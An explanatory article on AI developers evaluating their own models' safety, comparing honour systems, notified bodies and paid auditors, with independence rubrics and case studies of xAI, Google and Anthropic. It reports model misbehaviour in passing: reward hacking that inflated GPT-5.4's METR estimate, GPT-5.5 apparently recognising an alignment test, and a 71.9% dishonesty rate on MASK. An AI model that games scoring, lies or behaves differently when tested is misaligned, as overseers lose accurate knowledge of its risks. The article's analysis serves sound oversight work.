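# Self-grading in AI safety evaluation: honour systems, notified bodies without a fixed standard, and auditors paid by the developer

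## What it means for a developer to grade its own model

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do, how the model tends to behave, and whether the protections around it work. The company that built the model, its developer, usually runs these tests itself or chooses who does. Critics say companies are grading their own homework. Defenders answer that nobody else knows the model well enough to test it properly.

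*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. In practice, testers run a model through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They also use "red teams", who act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards, and they test for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

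Companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they make decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Since 2023, several leading developers have published safety frameworks built around if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use. The level of capability that triggers this response is called a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Internal teams measure whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

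Legislators have begun to require such tests but mostly leave them to the developer. The main duties in California's SB 53 (2025; text in the AGORA database of AI law) apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a framework, set out the thresholds it uses, review its assessments before it deploys a model, and publish a summary of the results. It must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but the statute sets no minimum for their involvement. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to evaluate its own model, including through adversarial testing. Illinois has gone further. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,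 2026), a July 2026 law will require large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028.

### Seven decisions inside an evaluation

Only part of an evaluation is measurement. Someone also has to decide what to test, where to set the threshold, who runs the test, who scores it, how to interpret the score, what to publish, and what to do about the result. Each of these decisions can change the verdict, or what the public learns of it, even when the model stays the same.

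A developer that grades its own model chooses which dangers to test for, and a danger that nobody tests for won't appear in the findings. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as child sexual exploitation or discrimination at scale. The developer must also choose which version to test, such as the bare model or the model with its filters switched on.

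AI safety frameworks often define their thresholds in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that they typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, and loose wording allows that decision to be made after the scores are known.

Whoever runs a test chooses its set-up, which can greatly affect the result. For the long tasks that current models work through, the set-up includes the tools, the surrounding software (called a harness) and the budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by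 up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An honest tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have understated how dangerous the model was.

The scorer, a person or another AI model, decides what counts as success. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

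Even a sound score has to be interpreted. OpenAI also describes a test in which Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high marks would lead to retraining or a blocked release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples. From the same data, one reader could report that the model was honest and another that it had recognised the test. A red team's failure to find anything is also open to interpretation, because testers with little access or time often miss bugs.

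*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context, covering the goal of the test, the access, time and money available, and who chose the auditors and who paid them. Public reports seldom include all of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. California's statute lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the cuts and keep the originals for five years.

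After testing a model, the developer decides whether to release it, delay it, add safeguards or stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. So even a company that tests carefully and publishes candidly can be the only judge of whether the risk is worth taking.

Self-grading means that the developer controls at least one of these seven decisions. Almost every evaluation of a leading model meets this definition, if only because the developer nearly always decides what to do with the score. Because the label covers so many cases, it matters which decisions the developer controls and how many. Kalkar and colleagues similarly write that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public, and how people interpret the results.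 Payment is not among the seven because it is a commercial tie that doesn't fix a result directly, though it may influence whoever makes one of the decisions.

An outsider's involvement also doesn't prove that the developer has given up control. Adan and colleagues distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having authority over its design, methods and publication. Their example is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents that involved governments, not companies. Kenyan researchers built new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. An expert whom a developer invites to write test questions may similarly have little authority over the evaluation.

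### Three forms of self-grading

The field has no settled names for the main forms of self-grading. "Honour system", "unanchored notified body" and "retained auditor" are only descriptions.

In an honour system, the developer sets the standard, runs the test and reports the result, and no outsider checks it. The company makes all seven decisions itself. The public has to rely on the company's word, backed at most by legal bans on misleading statements. The ban in SB 53, for example, exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

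In EU law, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products against legal requirements. If it has neither a fixed external standard to apply nor evidence it obtained independently of the developer, it has to rely on the developer's file for both the criteria and the facts. The developer then still largely grades its own model, even though the certificate is official. A harmonised standard could supply the missing criteria. This is a European technical standard that, once officially referenced, gives products that meet it a presumption of compliance.

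A retained auditor is a separate organisation that the developer selects, engages or pays. It may design its own tests and reach its own conclusions, but the developer has decided who runs the test. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

### Why developers test their own models

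Developers have legitimate reasons to grade their own models, and the most obvious is access. Their staff can look at training data, internal documents and unreleased versions whenever they need to. In December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer does, although Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

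Developers also know what they built. For this reason, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) assigns them primary responsibility for evaluating the AI system. They also see a model before anyone else does. The leading companies hold internal systems more capable than those they have released, so for a time nobody outside can test such a system without an invitation. Testing it only after release is too late to inform the decision to release it. Some secrecy is also defensible. Developers withhold details of how an attacker might use a model to make a weapon because those details could help the attacker.

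The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave self-testing qualified support in its 2024 report on AI accountability. In the chapter *Independent Evaluations*, it judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at the time. It also reported a software trade association's warning that companies forced to publish their self-assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly. The association had an obvious stake in that argument, but a team that expects every finding to make the news does have a reason to look less hard.

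The implications are disputed. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, a position that also serves its members' interests. Kalkar and colleagues want stronger independent verification but accept that a developer's own testing is sometimes enough. They think the need for an outside check depends on how the model is used. For example, a model may warrant one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

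### The standard objection

In the same chapter, NTIA made an early official case against self-evaluation. It wrote that entities that evaluate themselves "may be more forgiving than external evaluators". The IEEE, an engineers' professional association, had told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". NTIA concluded that self-assessments would often be the starting point for independent evaluation but were unlikely to be sufficient without it.

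*Data-Centric Governance* (2023) compares testing AI with crash-testing cars. A manufacturer would find it very hard to cheat a properly constructed crash test, but an AI developer that holds the test data can train its model on that data, which makes a high score nearly meaningless. This can also happen by accident, when test questions end up in the text a model learns from.

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the objection to self-grading, which concerns both ability and incentives. The people who built a system share assumptions about it and may miss what an outsider would notice. The company that wants to ship a product also decides when it is too risky to ship, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

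The paper's most direct evidence from AI supports the point about ability. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This suggests that outside testers help, but it doesn't show that the developers' own staff had been grading generously. The paper relies heavily on the history of other industries for its case about incentives, including the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a regime that left much of the certification to the manufacturer. That is a serious precedent, but it doesn't measure how much AI evaluations are biased in the developer's favour. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could expect more business from the audits it recommends.

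*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes a harder line, calling self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. This claim is stronger than the paper's evidence for it. Part of that evidence concerns attacks on AI tools already in use, which no pre-release test can detect, whether the developer or an outside evaluator runs it.

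*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) grants that companies' self-evaluations are often methodologically sophisticated and commendably transparent, but objects that the companies are still evaluating themselves. Better methods cannot change that. The objection is about whether outsiders have reason to believe a result, which may be correct even if nobody outside the company can vouch for it.

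### Conflict of interest, broken procedure, wrong verdict

Arguments about self-grading go astray when they treat three different complaints as one.

- A conflict of interest lies in someone's position: a company with a launch date decides whether its own model is safe to launch.
- A broken procedure is a fault in the test: a task lacks a file that it needs, no model can solve it, and the score understates what the model can do.
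- A wrong verdict is a false conclusion: a developer declares a model below the threshold when its capabilities are above it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A team with a strong incentive to pass its model can still run a sound test and report the right result. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was inflated because the model exploited flaws in an outside evaluator's tests, and reviewers corrected it. A bad test can also give the right result by luck. A wrong verdict does not establish whether anyone meant to mislead, which is why financial auditing, as Brundage and colleagues note, distinguishes sharply between error and fraud.

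Each complaint also requires different evidence. A contract or payment record can be enough to establish a conflict of interest. Showing that a procedure is broken requires seeing the tasks, transcripts and scoring. Proving a verdict wrong usually requires an accident or a second, better measurement of the same model, and the developer controls the access needed for that measurement. We should therefore expect many documented conflicts and few proven wrong verdicts, whatever the true error rate.

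## How to tell the three forms apart

A published safety report rarely shows who made each of the seven decisions behind it. Outsiders can more easily find out who appoints and pays the evaluator, what standard the evaluator applies, where its evidence comes from, and whether it can publish an unfavourable result. Who decides to release the model doesn't help to tell the forms apart, because the developer nearly always makes that decision in all three.

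### Four questions to ask of an evaluation

A developer can pick a lenient evaluator if the choice is its own, and it can decline to rehire an evaluator it pays. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluators usually get access because a company either invites them or commissions and pays them. The company controls the terms in both cases, so an unpaid evaluator isn't necessarily independent. A fee that doesn't depend on the result doesn't guarantee independence either, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

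The standard is the rule that determines whether a measurement counts as a pass or a fail, and outsiders often have no standard of their own to apply. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI had no universally accepted set of audit criteria, and no set that was detailed enough. Even an honest and competent auditor may therefore have to judge a company against its own policy.

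Evidence can come from the evaluator's own tests, repeats of the developer's tests, or documents the developer wrote. Kalkar and colleagues, quoting Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), describe an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They want evaluators to be able to return a finding of insufficient evidence. Otherwise, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the material that would produce one.

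Finally, an evaluator that can report a problem only to the developer may still make the model safer, but nobody else can tell whether it found one. Adan and colleagues' definition of independent evaluation requires that evaluators be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources.

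In an honour system, the developer controls the answers to all four questions. If a notified body has no fixed standard, the developer still controls the standard applied and the evidence. If the developer pays an auditor, it controls the appointment, and the contract determines the answers to the other three questions.

### One promise, three reports

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it complies with under 5% of dangerous requests. Testers send 200 such requests and the model complies with 14, or 7%. The developer should then hold the model back, as it promised.

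Under an honour system, the company's staff review the 14 failures and rule that six were out of scope, perhaps because any textbook contains the same information. They drop those six and report 8 failures out of 194, or 4.1%. Dropping four would have left the rate at 5.1%, and dropping five would have left it at 4.6%, so the outcome depends on a few judgement calls.

Each of the six exclusions may be defensible on its own, but the staff reviewed only the failures. If they had applied the same rule to the 186 refusals and dropped the same share of those, the rate would have returned to about 7%. A better argument for the company is that 200 requests is a small sample. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would comply with 14 or more of them about one time in eight. That would justify running a larger test, but not deleting failures.

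Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record its plan before testing begins, then document and justify every later change, which would expose the deletions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same practice under its scientific name, pre-registration. In an honour system, though, nobody outside the company would see the plan unless the company published it.

Now suppose the developer goes to an unanchored notified body. The body's staff read the developer's file and find a written procedure for testing dangerous requests, a record that employees followed it, and a manager's signature. They correctly certify that the developer has a testing process, but they have no measurement of their own and no rule about what compliance rate would be too high. They would have issued the same certificate if the model had complied with 80 of the 200 requests.

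A retained auditor does better at first. It sends the 200 requests itself, counts 14 failures and tells the developer that the rate is 7%. But the contract lets the developer decide which figures appear in the report. The published version omits the 7% rate, though it describes the method and confirms that the auditor shared its findings with the company.

These three failures need different remedies. The honour system produced a verdict that was wrong by the standard the company had promised to use, and a second tester could have exposed the error. The notified body issued a certificate that contained no verdict on the model's behaviour, so it needed both a threshold and a measurement. The retained auditor reached the right verdict, and a second tester under the same contract would add little.

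### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Real arrangements often fall between these cases. An internal team may report to a different manager, or an outside firm may run its own tests with the developer's software. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a rubric for such differences of degree in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which they later revised in response to outside comments. They wrote it for audits of AI agents, which are systems that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision. Their worked example is an agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders, but the same problems arise when someone tests a model for a developer.

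Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade three properties:

- Principal independence (P) concerns who controls the auditor.
- Substrate independence (S) concerns shared technology. A system's substrate is the set of components it depends on: its underlying model, the data used to align it, its tools, its guardrails and its hosting. An AI auditor with the same substrate as the system under audit is likely to fail where that system fails.
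- Evidence independence (E) concerns who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate of the auditor's AI tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, guardrails, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
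| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component in common, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun; a separate route to the data | Records from a computing environment that proves which code produced them |

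Two rules stop an auditor from claiming too much. If either side withholds what its AI system is built on, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. When a human repeats a check, that check gets a substrate grade of 3, because a person shares none of the listed components with an AI system.

An audit's result is its three grades, written (P, S, E), and its overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints and pays an auditor to check the 5% promise, the audit earns a 3 for principal independence. The auditor uses the developer's own model to score the answers, so the substrate grade is 0. It also takes the record of the test verbatim from the developer's system, so the evidence grade is 0. The result is (3, 0, 0), and the overall grade is 0.

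The auditor has a public mandate, and the regulator has removed its motive for a lenient verdict, but it still can't see the failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer may also fail to recognise it as dangerous when acting as the grader, and the record may omit some of the requests that went badly. The auditor could then report 4% in good faith. Either zero alone would have produced the overall grade.

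### Why the lowest grade decides

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for the lowest-grade rule by imagining someone who wants an undeserved clean report and can attack the audit at any point. A captured auditor will sign any opinion, an AI grader with the same blind spots as the model will miss what the model missed, and altered records will support any conclusion. The attacker needs to succeed at only one of these points, so strength elsewhere gives no protection. Averaging the grades would hide this, because (3, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 2) both average 2, although in the first case the audited system wrote the only evidence.

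The argument assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that a 2 for evidence withstands roughly as strong an attack as a 2 for substrate. Taking the lowest grade makes sense only if that is true, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it, because the grades are ordinal, which means they have an order but no common unit of distance. If someone split one level of one scale into two, some audits would get a new overall grade although nothing about them had changed.

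Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared several ways of combining the three grades in a mathematical model of audits. For all 64 possible sets of grades, they calculated how likely the audit was to find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. They used the worst result across four kinds of fault, since an attacker would choose the kind that the audit handles worst. On a common scale, the lowest grade overstated this protection for 26.6% of the sets, and the average overstated it for 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it for only 15.6% but understated it for 34.4%, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade. These results are strong evidence against averaging but weaker evidence for using the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest-grade rule mainly because of the attacker argument and because the result is easy to read.

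The overall grade can also rank the worse of two audits higher. In the model, an internal team with an unrelated AI system and well-protected records, graded (1, 3, 3), finds and reports 51.6% of faults in the worst case. An audit graded (2, 2, 2) reaches only 45.8%, despite its higher overall grade. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family, graded (2, 0, 2), reaches 8.9%. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades and treats the overall grade as a summary.

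All these percentages follow from assumed numbers, for example that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party all of them. The paper doesn't test the rubric on real audits, and it warns readers not to quote the percentages as detection rates for any real system. It proposes a test in which known faults are planted in AI agents to count how many each kind of auditor finds. The one outside application it reports is by a company that graded its own verification service at P=2, and the paper notes that a self-awarded grade is itself a P=0 claim.

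### The notified body as a hard case

The rubric lists notified bodies, regulators and insurers as examples of third parties at grade 3 for principal independence. In their discussion of the EU's AI Act, Ghanem and Al-Bander again put assessment by a notified body at 3, and they put a developer's internal assessment at 1.

Under the Act, however, the provider generally chooses which notified body assesses its product. Designation by a member state makes a body eligible for the work but doesn't appoint it to a particular case. The rubric's decision rule limits grade 3 to auditors whom a third party both appoints and pays. A notified body that the developer picks doesn't qualify, despite its official status, and looks more like a licensed auditor hired by the developer.

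Grade 2 may be slightly too low for a notified body, because a state can withdraw its designation, while an ordinary contractor has no such status to lose. The scale has no step between 2 and 3. In many cases this won't affect the overall grade, because a body that only reads the developer's file has weak evidence, and that alone keeps its overall grade at 0 or 1.

More seriously, the rubric has no axis for the standard a body judges against. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays a body that uses its own tools and holds tamper-proof records. That body could score (3, 3, 3) even if it certifies only that a testing process exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this limit, writing that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". The rubric can therefore identify a body without a fixed standard only if its evidence is also poor.

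No axis covers publication either. The paper's model includes a chance that the auditor reports what it finds, but that chance depends on who appoints and pays the auditor. The retained auditor in the invented example is a separate organisation hired and paid by the developer, so it gets a 2 for principal independence whether or not its contract lets it publish the 7% figure.

The rubric handles the six deleted requests better. An authentic record can still be incomplete, so the revised version requires a statement of scope for every record that supports a conclusion. The statement must cover whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what the tester excluded and why. A developer that reported 8 of 194 would have to disclose the six requests it deleted. The statement appears beside the grades and doesn't change them. Whether the reasons for the exclusions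 were good enough again depends on the standard.

### How deep the audit goes

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rise with the auditor's time, access and freedom to investigate. In their view, a company's internal audit team isn't independent enough to give credible assurance, so its work doesn't qualify even for AAL-1.

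An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model and sees limited internal information, but takes most of the company's statements at face value. The audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal. An auditor that ran the 200 requests itself could find the 7%, but one that only reviewed the developer's figure of 8 in 194 might well accept the company's explanation for the missing six.

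An AAL-2 audit should reveal the deletions. The auditor spends months on the work, repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of its decisions, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picked results among the faults an audit at this level can detect. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, and it can miss problems in areas it didn't sample.

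AAL-3 removes most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to the models' internals, and may examine any part of the company. AAL-4 adds several separately chosen audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware, so that the conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

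Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

AAL-3 requires funding from a source other than the company under audit, so an auditor paid by the developer can reach AAL-2 at most. Such an auditor can also score no higher than 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's rubric, but the two numbers mean different things. An AAL-2 auditor may read many internal logs that the developer could have edited, and those logs would earn only a 1 for evidence. A brief test with tamper-proof records could earn a 3 for evidence and still be too shallow for anything above AAL-1.

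An assurance level also doesn't show how demanding the standard was. An auditor could become very confident of a trivial claim, such as that a testing process exists. Brundage and colleagues address this separately. They want auditors to work from criteria set in advance, to be free to choose their own measures, and to list in each report what they left out and any reservations. They also allow companies and auditors to publish a summary or a redacted version, so a high assurance level wouldn't by itself ensure that the 7% became public.

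### Who designs the test and who controls the machinery

Adan and colleagues (November 2026) address an aspect of control that the other two schemes cover only in part. Their framework is called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. They divide power into design authority (over the harms, tasks, measures and scoring rules) and infrastructure authority (over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test requires). Access concerns the terms on which others provide those resources, and adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits its setting. Independence is the evaluator's ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

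Design authority has two levels. Content authority means contributing tasks or translations, as the Kenyan researchers did in the 2025 joint exercise. Framework authority means deciding what counts as harm and how to score the answers. An auditor that wrote all 200 dangerous requests would have little control over the verdict if the developer defined "complies".

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects, using public documents. An African research community designed one of them, Uhura, a set of test questions in African languages. The Uhura team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. The team controlled the design but depended on access that others could withdraw, and Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial. No project in the sample with design authority alone received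 a higher rating. The two projects rated high, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment analysis, held both kinds of authority.

The pattern is less striking than it sounds. The paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so some link with control of infrastructure follows from its definitions, as it acknowledges. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical conclusion. PAAI has not yet been applied to auditors retained by leading developers, although a study of outside evaluators in high-income countries is planned.

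The distinction still helps with an auditor paid by the developer, who may be completely free to write the test but unable to run it without the developer's permission. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covers the access needed for a particular assessment. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can get such access on its own terms and keep it for the next model.

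They also count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't take it back at will during the funded period, but they don't give full weight to credits from a technology provider. By that reasoning, a fee paid under a contract the developer can't cancel may threaten an evaluator's independence less than free access the developer can end at short notice.

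## The honour system: developers that set the bar and report the score

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made a promise much like the invented one about dangerous requests: it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry (*Risk Management Framework*, xAI, 2025). The model also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI published the test results for a new coding model in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI released the model even though its dishonesty rate was 71.9%, well above the limit.

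Outsiders can rarely catch a breach so easily, because most developers describe their thresholds in words. Under an honour system, the company also decides what those words mean and can rewrite them.

### How a company grades its own model

A company starts by choosing which risks its framework will cover. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in that area. Google also describes levels for misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developers' intentions, but it calls them exploratory and sets no rule against releasing a model that reaches them.

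Next, Google turns each level into tests. Nobody can safely measure whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, so Google's staff use practice challenges instead. They set an "alert threshold" on those tests, low enough to warn them before a model reaches the critical level.

Developers also interpret their own scores. Grok Code Fast 1 got 28.7% on a set of practical virology questions on which human experts score 22.1%. xAI nonetheless concluded that the model "does not meaningfully change the risk landscape", because Grok 4, which it had already released, was stronger in every dangerous skill xAI measured. That reasoning works only if Grok 4 was safe enough, which was also xAI's judgement.

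Google's rules allow a similar comparison with competitors. A model that reaches a critical level for misuse may still be acceptable if other companies' public models are just as capable and have few protections. One more such model may add little risk, but if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model and what to publish, and it revises the framework for next time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers may update them as they learn more about the risks.

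Some of this discretion is necessary. Tests go out of date within months, and a company that strictly followed a bad test would hold back harmless models and release dangerous ones. But when a company changes or waives a rule, outsiders often can't tell whether it was justified in doing so.

### xAI and the 50% limit

MASK is designed to distinguish lying from ignorance. Testers record a model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then compare that with its answer when asked neutrally. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it.

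xAI answered the obvious objection in the model card itself. It suggested that its safety training might be partly to blame, because that training taught the model to answer any query without clear criminal intent. It then argued that the result raised no serious concern, since it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

Another passage in the card undercuts this argument. xAI says it ran the same tests as on Grok 4 because customers can use the model for general chat, but it apparently didn't consider that a reason to act on the result.

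xAI had another defence available. Its framework allows that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risk that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted parties. xAI didn't invoke this clause for Grok Code Fast 1, which it sold through its own programming interface and through partner companies. If the clause did cover that release, it could cover almost any release, and the 50% limit would bind xAI only when xAI wanted it to.

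Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use. xAI had not answered his wider criticism of the framework. The Information reported the breach the week California's governor signed SB 53.

Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Her argument is plausible, but xAI ran MASK on the model alone, without the software that lets it edit files and run programs, so the 71.9% result doesn't measure how honestly the model reports on its own coding work.

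The score doesn't show that the model was dangerous, either. Stein-Perlman himself thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that even meeting xAI's limits would be little evidence of safety. xAI may have been right that the release was harmless. But the numerical limit it had published less than a week earlier didn't stop the release, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Nearly a year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

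To its credit, xAI published the MASK score. Nobody would have known about the breach if it had left the score out of the card. Its other limit is harder to check because it applies to an internal set of questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the card contains no result labelled as coming from that set. xAI reports that the model answered none of the requests in a broader set about serious crimes, including ones involving weapons, and 17% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test for AI agents. Neither figure shows whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit.

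Some people were using the model before any of these results appeared. xAI said in its launch announcement that it had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic" and had since deployed several new versions in response to feedback.

### Google and the meaning of "material"

Google promises a risk assessment when it first deploys a new frontier model to outside users, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It need not repeat the steps of an assessment where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate". Google decides whether a change is material, largely from its own tests.

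On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that improves Gemini 3's answers to hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety Google had assessed the previous November, had scored 31.1%. Critics noticed that Google published the new capability results without any safety results.

According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. The blogger Zvi reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had to correct its initial statement. Google then said that the gain in capability didn't technically trigger the framework's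 requirements, but that it had done extra testing and would share the results shortly.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a full assessment that concentrated on Deep Think mode. In the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that the model reached none of the critical levels. It was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, though, averaging 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks where the earlier model averaged 1.04 and the human baseline was 1. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no other model had consistently solved.

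Gallagher infers from the timing that the February update was already running on the new model while Google was citing the old model's evaluation. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives her some support. Google didn't specify in the model card which model the update used, so her inference is reasonable but unproven.

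Google has some grounds for its position. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had already described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. A model can score higher just by using more computing on each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 also has no direct connection with weapons or hacking.

Google can also point to its safety buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so that buffer was partly used up and Google had more reason than usual to test again before the update.

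The later assessment suggests that Google was right, by its own standards, to launch. But for a week the public had only a spokesperson's assurance, and the detailed results came out after people were already using the update. A rise from 31% to 85% on a hard benchmark also seems clearly to be a material increase in performance.

### Anthropic and the withdrawn pause

A company can also withdraw a promise it finds too burdensome. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. The policy committed Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if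 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic publicly defended the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason more relevant to self-grading. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

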